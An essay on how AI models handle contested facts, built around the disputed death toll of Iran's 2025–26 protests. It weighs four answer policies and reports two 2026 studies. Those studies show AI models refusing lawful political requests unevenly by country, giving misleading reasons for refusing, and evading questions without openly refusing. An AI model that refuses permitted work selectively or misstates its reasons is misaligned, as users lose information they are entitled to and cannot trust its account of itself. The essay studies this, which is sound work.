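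Two human rights organizations published their own counts. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) documents 3,428 deaths and suggests the true number could be around 25,000. *The Crimson Winter* (2026), by the human rights news agency HRANA, covers the first fifty days. HRANA confirmed 7,007 deaths and was still reviewing another 11,744 cases.

Other high figures came from news media. In mid-January, Iran Human Rights listed several unverified figures, including more than 12,000 from Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based abroad. Later that month, the channel raised its figure for the same two days to more than 36,500, according to Prothom Alo's *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over 6,000*.

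| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government | 3,117 | Total from a state foundation |
| Iran Human Rights | At least 3,428 | Documentation from sources it considers reliable |
| Israeli intelligence | 5,000 | Intelligence assessments |
| HRANA | 7,007 | Individual cases it confirmed |
| Iran International, first figure | More than 12,000 on 8–9 January | Claim by its editorial board |
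| CBS News | About 20,000 | Two sources inside Iran |
| Iran Human Rights, extrapolation | About 25,000 | Official total, scaled up for past underreporting |
| Iran International, later figure | More than 36,500 on 8–9 January | Reports, documents and sources |

The UN mission also gives the figure of 7,000, but it is almost certainly repeating HRANA's count. It credits the figure to "a credible human rights organization" and adds that the dead included up to 6,500 protesters and over 230 children. HRANA counted 6,488 protesters and 236 children. The mission wrote in March that it could not yet make a precise estimate of its own.

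### Repeating the official version

Official figures have some advantages. A named body answers for them, and an anonymous forger can't easily change them. Governments also run the morgues and registries, so they can often count better than anyone else, as Soviet officials did at Sverdlovsk. For most questions, such as the date of an election or the population of a city, a model can safely give the official answer.

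In the Iranian case, a model with this policy would answer that 3,117 people died in "terrorist incidents," which is how the state foundation described the deaths, according to The Express Tribune (2026). That answer is probably wrong about both the number of deaths and who caused them. Witnesses told the UN mission that they saw security forces fire on crowds with rifles and heavy machine guns. Human Rights Watch (2026) interviewed 21 people, including witnesses, relatives and medical workers, and found that many protesters had gunshot wounds to the head or torso.

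The official categories are unreliable even if the total is an honest count. Witnesses told the UN mission that the authorities made some families say terrorists had killed their relatives and made others say the dead belonged to the Basij, a pro-government militia. A count based on those statements would get the categories wrong. The government classed 690 of the 3,117 deaths it counted (22%) as those of "rioters," while 93% of the deaths HRANA confirmed were of protesters, not including children.

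The model could attribute the figure, as in "Iran's government says that 3,117 people died," but a reader who sees only that sentence will still come away with the wrong idea, even though it is true. The policy also doesn't specify which official version the model should repeat when governments disagree. This problem arises with the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February, after which the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that some American strikes were a war crime.

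### Listing the claims

A model that only reports who said what doesn't have to decide who is right, and readers can make up their own minds. In the first days of an event this may be the best anyone can do. According to Iran International (2026), Mai Sato, a UN special rapporteur, did much the same in January when she gave both the official figure and the estimates in the tens of thousands, and added that nobody could verify either.

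A bare list makes an anonymous tip look as reliable as a count of individual cases. A reader who averaged the eight figures in the table would get about 14,000, a number that no source supports. The most extreme claim would also have the most influence on the average. If someone invented a figure of 100,000 and the model added it to the list, the average would rise to about 23,500.

The order and emphasis of a list also affect what readers remember. Salari (2026) gives a range from 3,100 to over 30,000 deaths, but the headline, *Iran protests death toll could surpass 30,000, reports claim*, includes only the top of the range. A model has to make such choices too, because it must put something first and leave something out.

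The list is much more useful if the model explains where each figure came from. Readers can judge which figure deserves more trust when they see that "HRANA confirmed 7,007 individual deaths" and "a television channel cited documents it has not published." But choosing which grounds to mention already involves weighing the evidence, and most readers will then ask the model which figure is more likely to be right. If the model has good reasons to prefer one, withholding them achieves little.

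### Declining to answer

There are reasonable grounds for caution, but they would justify declining to answer only if refusals affected all governments equally, and two studies published in 2026 suggest that refusals are uneven. A wrong answer about a massacre can do serious harm, and a model usually can't question the witnesses. The conversation itself could endanger a user who lives in the country concerned. A developer may also want to stay out of politics altogether.

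The first is *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. It chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

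For each place, the Board picked four targets, such as a named leader or the ruling party, and sent every model seven requests about each target, repeating each request five times. This produced 13,524 responses. All the requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, where none of the ten places' speech laws applied.

| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
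|---|---|---|
| Critical protest flyer or satirical poem | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion of a government or leader | 41% | 41% |
| Content that justifies or satirizes violence | 94% | 92% |

The difference in the first row was statistically significant. Taiwan was an exception among the permissive places, with the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. The opinion figures need careful reading because the Board counted an answer as a refusal if it gave both sides without saying yes or no. A model that only lists claims would therefore be counted as refusing every time.

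The models' explanations were often misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer against Xi Jinping "or any other political leader," but wrote one against Donald Trump or King Charles every time. Gemini 3 Pro told its supposedly Australian user that it couldn't violate Thailand's laws against insulting the king. The Board could not establish why the models behaved this way and warns that the reasons a model gives don't reliably identify the cause.

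In the second study, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and set each in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The Chinese model Kimi provided a practical plan for organizing a petition in Canada, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

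| Developers | Refused when set in China | Set in a foreign country | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (four models) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American (four models) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Each model received the same requests in all three settings, so a general tendency to refuse can't explain these gaps. The setting mattered for the American models too. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups of developers in how far their models' refusals concentrated on politics, and they don't claim that Chinese regulation caused the results.

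The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organizing people. They refused 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion and 59.7% of those that would mobilize others, and the gap remained when the activity supported the government. They still refused 42% of the requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone. They avoided the request without openly refusing in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English, so a count of refusals would miss many of these evasions.

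Both studies asked models to help with political speech or activity, which is different from asking what happened. There is much less evidence on factual questions. Radio Free Asia's *Lessons from testing AI on the truth of Tiananmen* (2025), an opinion article, describes a test in which four models were asked to introduce the events of 1989. Two American models answered and two Chinese models declined. A test of four models on one main question can't show how common this pattern is.

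The unevenness still matters for factual questions, because a refusal helps whoever wanted the information hidden. If a model declines to discuss the deaths in Iran, the user has only what they have already heard, which may be the government's 3,117 or the television channel's 36,500. One reply is that the model should decline only the part it can't answer. It can truthfully say that nobody can give an exact death toll, and then say what the evidence does show. If it does refuse, it should say so openly and not cite a rule that it ignores for other countries.

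### Weighing the evidence

Weighing uses information the other policies throw away, which is its main advantage. In the Iranian case, the government had little reason to invent deaths, so the total is almost certainly at least 3,117. HRANA's count raises the likely minimum to about 7,000. HRANA calls its figure a minimum, lists sources for the deaths, and publishes names with ages and places when it is safe to do so. It may have wrongly included some deaths, but it has probably missed more.

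HRANA's unfinished cases give a rough idea of how many more deaths there might be. A country bulletin, *Protests of December 2025 to January 2026*, cites a human rights news agency, apparently HRANA, which had confirmed 6,221 deaths and was investigating 17,091 cases on 28 January. By the end of the fifty days, confirmed deaths had risen by 786 to 7,007, and cases under review had fallen by 5,347 to 11,744. If no new cases arrived in between, about 15% of those that left the review became confirmed deaths. Confirming the same share of the remaining cases would add about 1,700 deaths, for a total of roughly 8,700.

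That could easily be too low. HRANA may have set aside real deaths for lack of evidence, and frightened families may never have reported a death to anyone.

The highest figures have weaker support. Iran Human Rights based its estimate of 25,000 on the fact that the state has announced only about 12% of the executions the group recorded over the past five years. If the official toll of 3,117 deaths also covered only 12% of the total, the total would be about 26,000. But officials may conceal an execution in a prison much more easily than a shooting in a crowded street. The method also produces a higher estimate when the government admits to more deaths. An official toll of 6,000 would have doubled the estimate to 50,000, although a fuller admission should suggest that officials were hiding less.

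Iran International may have found new evidence when it tripled its figure, but without the documents nobody outside the channel can tell. Taking all this together, I would give roughly these probabilities for the protests' first fifty days:

| Deaths | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 7,000 | 10% |
| 7,000 to 11,999 | 50% |
| 12,000 to 19,999 | 25% |
| 20,000 or more | 15% |

These are judgments, and another careful reader could reasonably shift ten points from one row to the next.

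Current models weigh sources badly, since they tend to favor official-looking and repeated text. A numerical estimate from such a model could make a poor judgment look precise. But a model that lists claims or repeats an official figure also has to choose sources, and the user can't see how it chose them. If a model gives an estimate and states its grounds, a user who distrusts HRANA can see that the estimate depends on HRANA and adjust it.

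### Who decides that records are suppressed

The estimate gives the official total little weight as an upper limit because Iran's government suppressed the evidence. Someone has to make that judgment, and a model that could simply declare any government untrustworthy would be able to dismiss any fact it liked. It is safer to rely on conduct that anyone can check. Four signs are useful, and each has a weaker form that shouldn't count for much on its own:

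| Sign | Iran | Too weak alone |
|---|---|---|
| Officials punish or prevent publication | Cut off communications; threatened bereaved families | A speech law that nobody enforces |
| Officials keep investigators out | Never let the UN mission in; left 32 of its 44 letters unanswered | One unanswered letter |
| Officials have published falsehoods before | State media aired forced confessions after protests in 2022–23 | An error that officials corrected themselves |
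| Routine records are missing | Announced about 12% of executions, by Iran Human Rights' count | A late report from an understaffed agency |

The Oversight Board cites a UNESCO finding that 160 countries still treat defamation as a crime. To avoid counting most of the world as restrictive, the Board required evidence that the authorities actively enforced such laws, as well as evidence that the laws existed.

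A model should ask the same questions about democracies. The UN mission wrote to Israel's government in October 2025 and had received no answer by March. One unanswered letter is only a small sign of suppression, so the model should look for other signs before drawing a conclusion. It should also ask whether the United States has published the targeting records for its strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, let outsiders examine them, or punished anyone for leaking them.

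Minab also shows why the judgment should cover a particular subject, not a whole country. Iran's government wanted to hide the protesters' deaths, but it had a strong reason to publicize the deaths of children killed by an American missile. If its figures for the school are wrong, they are more likely to be too high. The UN mission's figure fell slightly, from reports of over 165 deaths in March to more than 150 in September, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

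Some gaps in the evidence have nothing to do with suppression. A hiring freeze left the UN mission with about 20% of its staff for several months, and the mission had no interpreter between English and Persian for five months. Understaffing may be part of the reason it had no death toll by March.

I would want at least two of these signs, on the same subject and from the same period, before treating official silence as uninformative. The model should name the signs in its answer so the user can dispute them.

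### Forged testimony and dangerous rumors

If models give weight to unofficial testimony, people will have a reason to forge it. Suppose a set of witness accounts would appear 50% of the time if a massacre had happened and 1% of the time if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 50, which raises a 10% estimate to about 85%. Now add a 10% chance that someone would forge such accounts whether or not there was a massacre. The accounts would then appear 55% of the time if it had happened and about 11% of the time if it hadn't. The ratio falls to about 5, which raises the 10% estimate to only about 36%.

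The number of accounts makes little difference if one forger could have written them all. Accounts are more credible when they are connected to something a forger would struggle to produce. A list of 7,007 dead people with names, ages and home towns would be much harder to invent than a death toll of 36,500, because neighbors could point out that some of the people never existed. HRANA also says it checks for fabricated and AI-generated material.

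The other policies are also vulnerable to forgery. A model that lists claims would include the forged one, and a model that repeats official versions would pass on whatever a government made up. States are also in the best position to publish large amounts of their own text online, as the amount of Chinese state media in training data suggests.

Some rumors are dangerous even if they might be true. The leaflets in North Maluku helped to set off killings because they blamed a group that lived nearby. What a model says should therefore depend on what a user could do with a claim. If there is a 30% chance that soldiers are shooting on a certain road, the model should pass that on, since the user can take another road. It should not pass on a claim that a particular neighbor is a police informer, even one that is 70% likely to be true, because this could lead a mob to attack the neighbor, which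 would be wrong even if the claim were true.

Official versions can be dangerous in the same way. On 10 January, Iran's prosecutor general declared that all the protesters had committed "enmity against God," which carries the death penalty. The director of Iran Human Rights warned that the government was blaming terrorists for the deaths to prepare for death sentences. By September, Iran had executed at least 29 men in connection with the protests, according to Global Issues. A model that repeated the story about terrorists would have spread an accusation against people facing execution.

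### Protecting witnesses

A model can put a witness in danger by combining details that are harmless on their own. One of the UN mission's sources described a hospital in Isfahan where surgeons had to remove the eyes of some 450 protesters. The mission didn't identify the source. A user could ask a model with a search tool which doctors worked there, who was on duty that week and which of them later left the country. Security forces reportedly arrested medical workers for treating protesters, so a correct guess could send someone to prison.

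The model should refuse to help identify the source, though it can still use the testimony. Saying what kind of witness someone was and how they knew is usually enough, as in "a person with knowledge of the hospital." The model should also keep what users tell it about their own relatives out of its answers to other people.

HRANA left some of the dead off its published list to protect relatives and witnesses, so outsiders can't verify all 7,007 deaths. Some of the count therefore depends on trusting HRANA, and a model should allow for this by giving a wider range. It shouldn't demand every name, because that would punish HRANA for being careful.

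### The charge of political bias

Any estimate of the deaths in Iran will displease someone, and governments have begun to take an interest in how models answer such questions. According to *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026), the US Federal Trade Commission asked in July 2026 for comments on a proposed policy about AI companies that secretly produce "ideologically motivated distortions in a response to a factual question."

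Developers have published general aims on political bias. *LLM Civic Discourse Convening* reports that OpenAI says ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and pursues this mainly through objectivity. It adds that some critics consider neutrality a poorly defined and possibly harmful goal. The Oversight Board quotes Anthropic's aim to "train Claude to be politically even-handed" and found that Claude models often answered requests for an opinion with facts or several perspectives. xAI, which makes Grok, aims to "maximize" user control.

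These aims suit questions of opinion, such as whether to support a government. They are harder to apply to a death toll, which has a correct answer even if nobody knows it. Being even-handed about facts should mean holding every government to the same standard of evidence. It doesn't require placing the estimate halfway between a government's figure and its critics' figure.

Developers' rules about local law could also cause problems. The Oversight Board notes that many of these companies tell users not to break the laws where they live. A model that applied this user rule to its own answers might follow Iran's laws when answering a reader in Australia.

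Developers can test for bias by borrowing the method of Liu and colleagues. They could give a model the same counts, denials and witness accounts, set once in Iran, once in an American ally and once in an invented country. The model's estimate should change only if the real governments' past conduct justifies it. If the model accepts a denial from the ally but not the same denial from Iran, and can't cite any difference in their past conduct, it is biased.

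### An answer written out

The following answer puts the fourth policy into practice for a user who asks how many people died in the Iranian protests:

> Probably between 7,000 and 20,000 people were killed (about a 75% chance), though nobody has an exact count. Most were protesters, and the evidence indicates that security forces killed most of them. The best-supported figure comes from HRANA, a human rights news agency, which confirmed 7,007 deaths in the first fifty days, including 207 members of the military and government forces. It was still reviewing another 11,744 cases. Iran's government gives a total of 3,117 and blames terrorists. I treat that number as a minimum because the government cut off communications, kept UN investigators out and pressured families to hide how their relatives died. Some media reports and one human rights group's extrapolation put the toll between 20,000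 and 36,500. I give that range only about a 15% chance because the reports rely on unnamed sources or unpublished documents, and the extrapolation assumes that Iran hides protest deaths as often as it hides executions. My estimate would change if HRANA finished reviewing its cases or if Iran let investigators examine its morgue and hospital records.

A user who wants one sentence could get "Probably 7,000 to 20,000, mostly protesters killed by security forces, though the government admits only 3,117."

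On 12 January, the right answer would have been much vaguer. The government had not yet published a total, and the communications shutdown had begun four days earlier. Videos had just appeared of families searching for relatives among what looked like hundreds of body bags at the Kahrizak morgue, south of Tehran. A model could have said that the dead very likely numbered in the hundreds at least and quite possibly in the thousands, and that anyone who gave an exact figure was guessing.
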